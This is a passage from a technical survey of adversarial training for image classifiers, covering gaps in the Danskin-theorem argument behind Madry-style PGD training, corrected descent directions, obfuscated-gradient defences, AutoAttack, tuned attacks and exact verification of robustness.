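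The later layers had changed too. The second layer's weights were sparse, and only filters connected to the three working channels mattered. In the output layer, the constants that make each digit more or less likely by default differed widely. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to imitate with small perturbations, so the network learned to predict them less readily. A second network, trained from different random initial weights, developed the same kind of first layer and a similar pattern of constants.

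They then built the features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled these networks on every test image. Thresholding alone is evidently not enough, and the rest of the network has to learn to work with it.

Whether thresholding works also depends on the dataset. MNIST digits survive it because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. CIFAR-10 photographs hold much of their content in intermediate shades, which a threshold would destroy. This probably partly explains why the same procedure gave 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10.

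## Does each training step lower the worst-case loss?

Each step of Madry training moves the weights to lower the loss on one fixed set of attacked images, but the min-max objective is about the worst-case loss. After the weights move, a different perturbation may be the worst one, and its loss may be higher than the old maximum was. Mądry and colleagues argue as follows that a small enough step still lowers the worst-case loss:

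1. PGD finds a perturbation that maximises the loss on an image.
2. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at that perturbation describes how the worst-case loss responds to the weights.
3. Moving the weights against this gradient therefore lowers the worst-case loss.

Madry et al. acknowledged that their networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, and relied on experiments to show that the method works anyway. In 2023, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the conclusion does not follow even when every assumption holds.

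### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ. The worst-case loss is

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives the rate at which φ changes as the weights start to move in a direction h. It assumes that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then

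φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ)

Here S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that tie for the highest loss, and the dot product is the rate at which the loss under one of them changes. Only these perturbations affect how fast the worst-case loss changes, and its rate is the largest of theirs.

If there is only one worst perturbation δ*, the worst-case loss is differentiable in θ, with gradient ∇θ g(θ, δ*). Training can therefore treat the attacked pixels as constants, even though the best attack changes with the weights. For example, let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with a budget large enough to allow δ = θ. The worst δ is θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its slope is θ. Holding δ fixed at its worst value gives a slope of δ, which also equals θ.

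### The gap in the proof

Mądry and colleagues state a corollary for any maximiser, whether or not others tie with it: if the gradient there is not zero, its negative is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step that way lowers φ. Their proof sets h = ∇θ g(θ, δ*) and applies the theorem:

φ′(θ; h) ≥ h · h = ‖h‖² > 0

This is correct, but it shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient h, while the corollary requires it to fall in the opposite direction. The two are equivalent for a smooth function, but φ has a kink wherever several perturbations tie for the highest loss. In the direction −h, the theorem gives only φ′(θ; −h) ≥ −‖h‖², which limits how fast the loss can fall but doesn't show that it falls.

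The same reasoning holds for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses it for an attacker who lowers one loss by changing both an input and a model's weights, so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer. When several inputs tie for the lowest loss, lowering the loss on any one of them lowers the minimum, whereas lowering a maximum requires lowering the loss on every tied input.

An example with two weights, a and b, makes this concrete. Suppose that at (0, 0) two perturbations, P and Q, tie for the worst. The loss is a under P and −2a + b under Q, so the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). For any step size t above zero:

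| Change in the weights | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against P's gradient: (−t, 0) | −t | 2t | 2t |
| Against Q's gradient: (2t, −t) | 2t | −5t | 2t |
| Against the average of the two: (t/2, −t/2) | t/2 | −3t/2 | t/2 |
| Along (−1, −3): (−t, −3t) | −t | −t | −t |

Training on either perturbation alone, or on both with equal weight, raises the worst-case loss. A lower learning rate only makes the increase smaller. Another update direction, however, lowers the loss on both perturbations.

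### A corrected descent direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a way to find such a direction, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. It uses several perturbations δ_1, …, δ_M with high losses and mixes their gradients:

v = α_1 ∇θ g(θ, δ_1) + … + α_M ∇θ g(θ, δ_M)

The mixing weights α are never negative and add up to 1. DDi chooses them to make v as short as possible, then steps along −v, rescaled to length 1. In the example, the shortest mixture is 0.7 of P's gradient and 0.3 of Q's, which gives v = (0.1, 0.3) and a step along (−1, −3). If the shortest mixture is zero, no direction lowers all the tied losses to first order.

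In experiments on CIFAR-10, DDi training was more stable than PGD training and improved robustness faster early on. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and that current theory cannot explain why. Most image classifiers of the kind Mądry and colleagues trained use both batch normalisation and ReLU units.

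In a later test on a text classifier, DDi's apparent gain in robustness proved false. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied DDi to a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, the DDi model's accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 19.9% for PGD training and 17.8% for ordinary training. But the DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so small changes to a review barely moved its probabilities and gave the attack little guidance. When the attacker rescaled the model's outputs to a normal range while searching, then used the resulting reviews against the original model, accuracy fell to 18.4%. The false gain came from rescaling each gradient to length 1. Adding that step to PGD training had the same effect, with accuracy of 58.0% before the correction and 17.7%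 after it. This does not show that the CIFAR-10 gains were also false, but they need the same check.

### Why training can work anyway

Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties cause similar trouble. Suppose the loss under P in the example starts 0.01 higher than the loss under Q. P is then the only worst perturbation, and a small enough step against its gradient lowers the worst-case loss. But a step of size t lowers the loss under P by t and raises the loss under Q by 2t, so the worst-case loss falls only if t is below 0.005, and a closer tie would require an even smaller learning rate.

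Near-ties between perturbations seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points end far apart but with similar losses. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Latorre's co-author Cevher describes the same pattern and concludes that the worst perturbation is typically not unique. This pattern makes PGD look like a reliable attack, but it also weakens the descent argument.

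But training can succeed even if some steps don't lower the worst-case loss. Starting from the exact tie between P and Q, training can repeatedly step against the gradient of whichever perturbation has the higher loss, choosing P when they tie. With steps of size 1, the worst-case loss goes 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, so it rises on some steps but ends lower than it started. Seven of the ten steps go against P's gradient and three against Q's, the same proportions as in the DDi mixture, and together they move the weights by (−1, −3). P and Q are then tied again, and the cycle repeats at a lower loss.

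For losses that are convex in the weights (roughly bowl-shaped), a general theory supports this picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient, a generalised slope for functions with kinks. A step against a subgradient can raise the loss, but repeated steps approach the minimum if the step size shrinks suitably. With a fixed step size, the weights can keep oscillating around the minimum. For example, if the worst-case loss is |x|, a learning rate of 0.1 sends x from 0.05 to −0.05 and back forever. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the theory offers an explanation of how training behaves but doesn't guarantee that behaviour.

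Although the proof does not guarantee that each step lowers the worst-case loss, Mądry and colleagues recorded a steady fall in the loss on PGD images during training, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. These drops are consistent with weights bouncing across kinks in the loss, but ordinary training often produces them too. In the EPFL lecture notes *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2023) writes that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. Ordinary training has no step-by-step guarantee either, since an update that lowers the loss on one minibatch can raise it on the rest of the dataset.

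### Approximate attacks and networks with kinks

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attack finds a true maximum, whereas PGD may stop at a lower peak. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that for this reason the theorem does not strictly apply, and relies, as Mądry and colleagues do, on the method's good results. A one-weight example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows what can go wrong. Let x′ be an attacked input between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

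h(θ, x′) = max(θx′, 0)²

At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2, so a training step moves θ towards the solution at 0. At x′ = 0 the slope of the loss with respect to the input is zero, so an attack that starts there stays there. The loss and its gradient with respect to θ are also zero at that point, so training stops although the worst-case loss is still 1. A random start helps only if x′ is positive, in which case the attack climbs to 1. For every negative x′ the slope is zero and the attack cannot move.

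Mądry and colleagues answer the objection about lower peaks by restricting the allowed perturbations to some smaller set S′ in which the peak that PGD found is the maximum. They then apply the theorem to S′ and conclude that training makes progress against an attacker confined to it. Apart from the problem of ties, the conclusion does not cover perturbations outside S′, whose losses may rise. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good the evidence is that PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation in the whole box.

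ReLU units violate the smoothness assumption because their slope jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that the points where this happens have measure zero, so a randomly chosen point would almost never be one of them. But an attack does not choose points at random. The loss −|δ − θ|, for example, reaches its maximum over δ exactly at the kink, δ = θ, where the gradient for θ does not exist. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* sets out a version of Danskin's theorem for functions with kinks, which replaces gradients with sets of generalised slopes. This version needs further conditions on the kinks and still needs an exact maximiser.

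### Cross-entropy and classification errors

Even an exact solution to the inner problem would maximise cross-entropy, while what matters to a user is whether the classifier gets the image wrong. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that the two can conflict. Take ten classes, and suppose the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

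| Perturbation | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the error that B would have caused.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker and the defender different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. The attacker maximises the margin, which for a wrong class j is the network's score for j minus its score for the correct class y:

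M_j = f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

A positive margin for any wrong class j means that the network misclassifies the image. If the largest possible margin is zero or less, no perturbation within the budget causes an error. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker maximizes the margin, which is not the loss that the defender minimizes. The attacker's algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), searches for the largest margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the largest it finds. This takes nine searches for each CIFAR-10 image instead of one, and each search still finds only an approximate maximum.

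Cevher's lecture gives results on CIFAR-10 for the version of each network that did best during training and for the final one:

| Training attack | Clean, best | PGD with 40 steps, best | PGD with 40 steps, final | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

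BETA's main benefit is that it largely avoids robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. When the best version of each network is tested with Auto-PGD, the stronger attack, BETA gains less than a point over PGD training, even with twice as many steps. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit with much less computation by saving the best version of a PGD-trained network.

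A worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 rules out any error within the budget, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they also claim that using cross-entropy voids all guarantees of robustness. The conflict arises only when the highest loss is above that level, as it is for perturbation A. It matters little for the training images of the wide CIFAR-10 network, whose average loss under PGD was far below 0.69, provided PGD came close to the true maximum. It could matter a good deal for the standard-sized network, whose average was above 0.69.

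### What convergence theory proves

A convergence proof would show that training ends up near a good solution, even if some steps raise the worst-case loss. The existing proofs either cover settings much simpler than Madry training on images or establish a different result.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, come closest to a full result. They prove how many iterations adversarial training needs for a two-layer network of any width, from any starting weights. The proof assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the classes perfectly. Their attack maximises a lower bound on the classification error, so a high enough value guarantees a mistake, whereas ordinary PGD training maximises an upper bound. This change addresses the conflict that Robey and colleagues identified and lets Mianjy and Arora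 prove that the inner PGD attack converges. The proof does not cover practical training on CIFAR-10, because the photographs are not linearly separable in any useful sense and the networks that classify them well have many more than two layers.

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, replace PGD with a second neural network that learns to produce perturbations. They derive how fast the adversarial loss converges as the number of training examples grows. This result concerns how much data the defender needs and does not show that gradient steps will find the solution.

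*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that gradients are larger and vary more between batches in adversarial training than in ordinary training. This slows the outer optimisation, which usually updates the weights by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The paper proposes limiting each image's contribution to the update, and proves a convergence rate for this method that does not depend on the variance of the gradients.

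*PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) rules out one route to a more general proof. It shows that gradient descent-ascent can fail to converge even when a min-max problem meets the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition on both sides, for the defender's minimisation and the attacker's maximisation. The PL condition is often assumed in place of convexity in ordinary minimisation. It requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least some fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, so the gradient cannot vanish far from the optimum. Nobody has established the two-sided condition for deep networks. Gradient descent-ascent updates both players at the same time, as in free adversarial training. Madry training restarts the attack and runs it for several steps before each weight update, so the counterexample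 does not apply to it directly.

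## Does resisting PGD mean resisting every attack?

Madry training works as intended only if PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation for each image. Madry and colleagues claim that PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation that any first-order attack could find. First-order attacks rely only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and expect a network that resists it to resist every other first-order attack. Other researchers have tested the claim with stronger attacks and, on small networks, with exact solvers.

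### The restart experiment

The loss has many local maxima in the box around an image, and a gradient attack's starting point determines which one it reaches. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though adversarial training made them much lower.

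The runs ended at more than one maximum. Their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, so FGSM could not have found them.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only input gradients will find much higher loss maxima than PGD. They compare this restriction to one in cryptography, where security proofs usually cover only attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. The comparison is imperfect because the cryptographic limit allows any algorithm an attacker could run in that time, while the restriction to gradients excludes methods a real attacker could use with little computation, such as random search.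 They also acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist.

A short calculation shows how isolated such a maximum would have to be. If a fraction p of the starting points leads to it, the chance that 100,000 random starts all miss it is

(1 − p)^100,000

This is about 5% when p is 0.00003, so the experiment makes any larger fraction unlikely. But a region that fills such a small fraction of the box can still be wide when there are many pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a smaller box that covers 98.68% of the allowed range of every pixel fills only 0.9868^784, or about 0.00003, of the full box. The starting points that lead to a given maximum need not form a box, but random starts can miss a wide region.

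Five images are also too few to reveal a modest error in robust accuracy. If a better attack would lower accuracy by three points, it would change the outcome for 3% of images, and a random sample of five would contain none of them 86% of the time. Similar losses can also accompany different predictions. With only one serious rival class, a probability of 0.52 for the correct class gives a correct answer with a loss of 0.65, while 0.48 gives a mistake with a loss of 0.73. Finally, all the runs used the same algorithm and loss function, so they could not expose a weakness they shared.

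### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were claimed, but not proved, to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still existed. This is gradient masking built into the defence, whereas one-step adversarial training can cause a model to learn masking. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

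"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can deprive attacks such as PGD of useful gradients. Some defences include an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. Others alter the image or the network at random, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. A third group runs such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

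Each cause has a corresponding attack. Suppose a defence first cleans up an image with a function g and then passes it to a classifier f. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can run the defence normally but compute the gradient as if g had done nothing:

∇x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This is the simplest case of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws when the defence is random, and rewrites the input in terms of another variable when the defence uses a long chain of computations that the attacker needs to avoid.

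| Method | Dataset | How it works | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Detects altered images by their distance from neighbours | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Switches off units at random | 0% |
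| Randomisation | ImageNet | Resizes and pads the image at random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Adds multi-step images from another network | 15% |
| Madry training | CIFAR-10 | Trains only on PGD images | 47% |

The budgets vary, so not all the rows are comparable. Madry training scored 47% at a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 out of 255. Cascade adversarial training scored 15% at a budget of only 0.015, and Madry training scores more than 70% at that budget.

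Thermometer encoding shows that a weak attack can be misleading even when it is used in adversarial training. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually leave this string the same, so ordinary gradients are useless to an attacker. The developers designed an attack for the encoded images, trained a network on it as in Madry training, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of Madry training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one.

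The original results contained a warning. Adversarial images transferred from another network had lowered the accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been missing errors. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
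- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

In each case, an attack that should be stronger does no better than a weaker one. The list may miss some cases of masking, but it is easy to check. On CIFAR-10, Madry training passes the first two tests comfortably. Twenty-step PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, and white-box PGD lowers it more than PGD images transferred from an independently trained copy. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the paper's robustness claims, and they believe Madry training does not cause obfuscated gradients. They also found that adding PixelDefend to a Madry-trained network gave no extra robustness.

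### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues designed their attacks around each defence, which takes skill and time. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it. They found that even papers trying to follow published evaluation guidelines could overestimate robustness. Part of the problem was PGD's fixed step size, which Auto-PGD corrects, and part was cross-entropy. If z_i is the network's score for class i and p_i is its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

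∇x L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇x z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇x z_i

When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, every coefficient in this formula is close to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any answer. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88. Multiplying them by 100 gives the second class a probability of about e^−200, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. Extreme confidence had a similar effect in the text classifier trained with DDi.

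Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest score of a wrong class) / (largest score − third-largest score)

If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have scores of 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

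AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

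An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives the attacks' results on the two public-challenge networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, and on three CIFAR-10 defences by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al.

| Network | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
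| Madry, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon et al. | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao et al. | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang et al. | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the Madry CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point. On the other CIFAR-10 defences, at least one attack fails badly. FAB found no adversarial examples for the network by Xiao et al., leaving its accuracy at the clean 79.28%, while random search reduced it to 20.44%. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The Madry networks lost only 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on MNIST. Most of the CIFAR-10 drop came from maximising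 the same cross-entropy loss with better step sizes and more iterations.

The MNIST network shows clearer signs of masking, because Square Attack beats every gradient attack in the table by at least two points. The network's thresholding filters may be the reason. Suppose a filter ignores pixel values below 0.5, and a clean pixel has a value of 0.4. An attack is allowed to raise the pixel to 0.7, which would affect the later layers, but the gradient at 0.4 is zero, so BIM would not change it. PGD's random start puts the pixel above 0.5 only a third of the time. Square Attack's random search can try the higher value without needing a gradient. This would also explain why restarts lower accuracy so much on this network.

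Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) later improved on ordinary PGD by switching between loss functions during a single run. On a CIFAR-10 network from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD was 47.14% with cross-entropy, 46.62% with the margin loss and 47.62% with DLR. Alternating between cross-entropy and DLR lowered accuracy to 44.53%. The paper concludes that no loss is reliable enough on its own.

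### Tuned attacks and the public challenges

A general-purpose test may still miss errors that a determined attacker would find, so Mądry and colleagues invited people to attack their own networks. Alongside the MNIST contest, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *CIFAR10 challenge*, published the code and design of a CIFAR-10 network but kept its weights secret. Participants could change each pixel value by up to 8. The best transfer attack, which used PGD on a separately trained copy, left accuracy at 63.39%. The organisers released the weights in December 2017, and researchers have used the network as a target for white-box attacks ever since:

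| Attack | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2017 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 2018 | 44.71% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 2019 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted with added margin-loss runs | 2019 | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |
| PGD with diversified starts | 2020 | 44.00% |

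In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that the usual recipe for PGD, with cross-entropy and sign steps of constant size, was never the best choice for any network they had tested over the previous year. They usually start with the margin loss, a shrinking step size and Adam, an optimiser that adapts each step to earlier gradients. On the MNIST challenge network, tuned PGD with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts reduced accuracy to 88.21%. On CIFAR-10, however, adding more restarts eventually stopped improving the attack.

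A one-dimensional example shows how PGD can get stuck. Let the perturbation d range from −1 to 1, and let the scores of two wrong classes, minus the score of the correct class, be

Class B: −0.5 + 0.4d

Class C: −0.5 − 0.8d

The network makes a mistake if either number is positive. Class B's number never rises above −0.1, but class C's reaches 0.3 at d = −1. The margin loss uses only the larger of the two numbers. If PGD starts at a positive d, the larger number is class B's, so the attack moves right to d = 1 and fails. Half of all random starts fail this way, and two restarts succeed only 75% of the time. An attack aimed at class C alone moves left from any starting point and always succeeds.

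Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs PGD separately against each wrong class. They prove that this finds the best perturbation whenever the network is linear throughout the box of allowed inputs. In a million trials with random linear classifiers, three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could break. It succeeded on 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable, a case that is more common with good classifiers.

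Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear around each image, so the example is relevant to them. On four such networks, MultiTargeted with one restart per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. Of the 10,000 test images for the challenge network, MultiTargeted and its variant succeeded on nearly 50 where tuned PGD had failed. Random restarts can therefore give very similar results and still miss an error. On the MNIST network, which is much less linear, ordinary PGD with many restarts did slightly better than MultiTargeted.

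Choosing better starting points helps too. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) picks starting points that make the network's outputs more varied, then runs PGD from them. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.00% with about one-fiftieth of the computation MultiTargeted used. It also lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.13%, while the three attacks that did better in the *MNIST Challenge* lowered it to between 88.00% and 88.06%.

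Attacks that work in different ways therefore reduce each network to almost the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the remaining errors are hard to find, although most of the attacks use gradients in some form and could miss the same errors. It supports a modified version of the original conjecture, in which a tuned PGD attack with several loss functions comes close to the best known result. The standard 20-step attack with cross-entropy is weaker and overestimates the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by three points.

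### Exact verification

For a given image, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists. This is possible because each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But even fifty units allow 2^50 combinations of states, or about a quadrillion. Verifiers rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the problem remains intractable in the worst case.

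In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier called Reluplex to check both an attack and Madry training. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units, 24 per layer, and was 97% accurate. They trained one version normally and another with Madry training, then chose ten images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits. For each of these 90 cases, an iterative attack from Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example. The verifier then searched for one closer to the original image, halving the range of possible distances until it had found the smallest l-infinity distance to within 0.001.

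| Network | Cases the verifier finished | Average distance found by the attack | True average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Madry training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

In the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both networks, the average true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This proves that, for these cases, Madry training made the network harder to fool by any method on average. The gap between the distance the attack found and the true distance stayed at about 12% for both networks, whereas it should have widened if training had only weakened the attack. However, the true distance shrank in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%. The average of 0.165 is also well below the budget of 0.3 at which the much larger challenge network keeps 88% accuracy.

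A 12% gap can affect measured accuracy. If the closest adversarial example an attack finds is at a distance of 0.31, the true closest one might be at 0.273, and a test with a budget of 0.3 would wrongly count the image as robust. In many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Starting the attack from random points barely helped, but a small step towards the verifier's answer was enough for gradient descent to find it. Even 100,000 random restarts cannot rule out maxima this hard to reach. Carlini and colleagues still read the small average gap as support for the idea that first-order attacks are universal.

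Reluplex is slow. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), it can take a few hours to check one input on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact checks two to three orders of magnitude faster by turning the network into a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Suppose a ReLU unit has input x and output y, and x always stays between l and u within the box. If l is negative and u is positive, these constraints describe the unit exactly:

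y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

Setting a to 1 forces y to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces y to zero. If l is above zero, the unit is always on. Units that are always on or always off need no yes-or-no variable, so Tjeng and colleagues spend extra time calculating tight bounds when this could remove a variable. They also rule out wrong classes that can never have the highest score.

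These savings let them check networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. For one MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the other 95.62% were safe. On a small convolutional network trained for provable robustness, checking an image took 3.5 seconds on average. Across all the training methods and designs they tested, including Madry training, the verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack did, so gradient attacks were missing some errors.

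Exact methods have confirmed robustness in PGD-trained networks, including the small MNIST network that Wong and colleagues checked. None of these studies included the wide CIFAR-10 network. Progress with Reluplex has been modest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, but demonstrates the method on individual MNIST digits, using a network with 94.98% clean accuracy.

### Other norms and larger budgets

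An attack breaks a robustness claim only if it respects the threat model in that claim. The BPDA attack on thermometer encoding broke the original paper's claim by cutting accuracy from 80% to 30% with the same budget and norm. Athalye and colleagues note that it is often easy to find adversarial examples by ignoring the threat model. If a claim covers pixel changes of up to 8, an attack that changes a pixel by 20 shows a limit of the defence but does not disprove the claim. A claim can limit the size of the changes, but Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to restrict attackers to fewer than several thousand iterations, since making attacks slower does not make a defence more robust.

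A claim of robustness in one norm also doesn't cover attacks bounded in another. On MNIST, turning a single black pixel white changes it by 1, which exceeds an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Because only one pixel changes, the l1 and l2 norms of the change are also 1. Even a perfect defence against the l-infinity attacker therefore guarantees nothing against an l1 or l2 attacker with a budget of 1.

Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks with l2 attacks. They report quite good accuracy on MNIST even at an l2 budget of 4.5, where the changes can confuse people too. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) gives a less favorable assessment. It compares the l2 and l-infinity budgets at which the networks have the same accuracy, and finds that the l2 budget is only about 10% of the largest l2 norm that fits in the l-infinity box (8.4 for MNIST and 1.74 for CIFAR-10).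 Athalye and colleagues likewise cite work by Sharma and Chen from 2017 as evidence that training only on l-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other norms.

The MNIST result at an l2 budget of 4.5 may also be too high because the test used PGD. That budget is enough to turn 20 black pixels white, since √20 is about 4.47. Unlike the l-infinity budget, it lets the attacker raise these pixels past the threshold of the model's filters. But the filters give black pixels a gradient of zero, so PGD is unlikely to find this change even if it would fool the model. Square Attack or another gradient-free method would be a better test.

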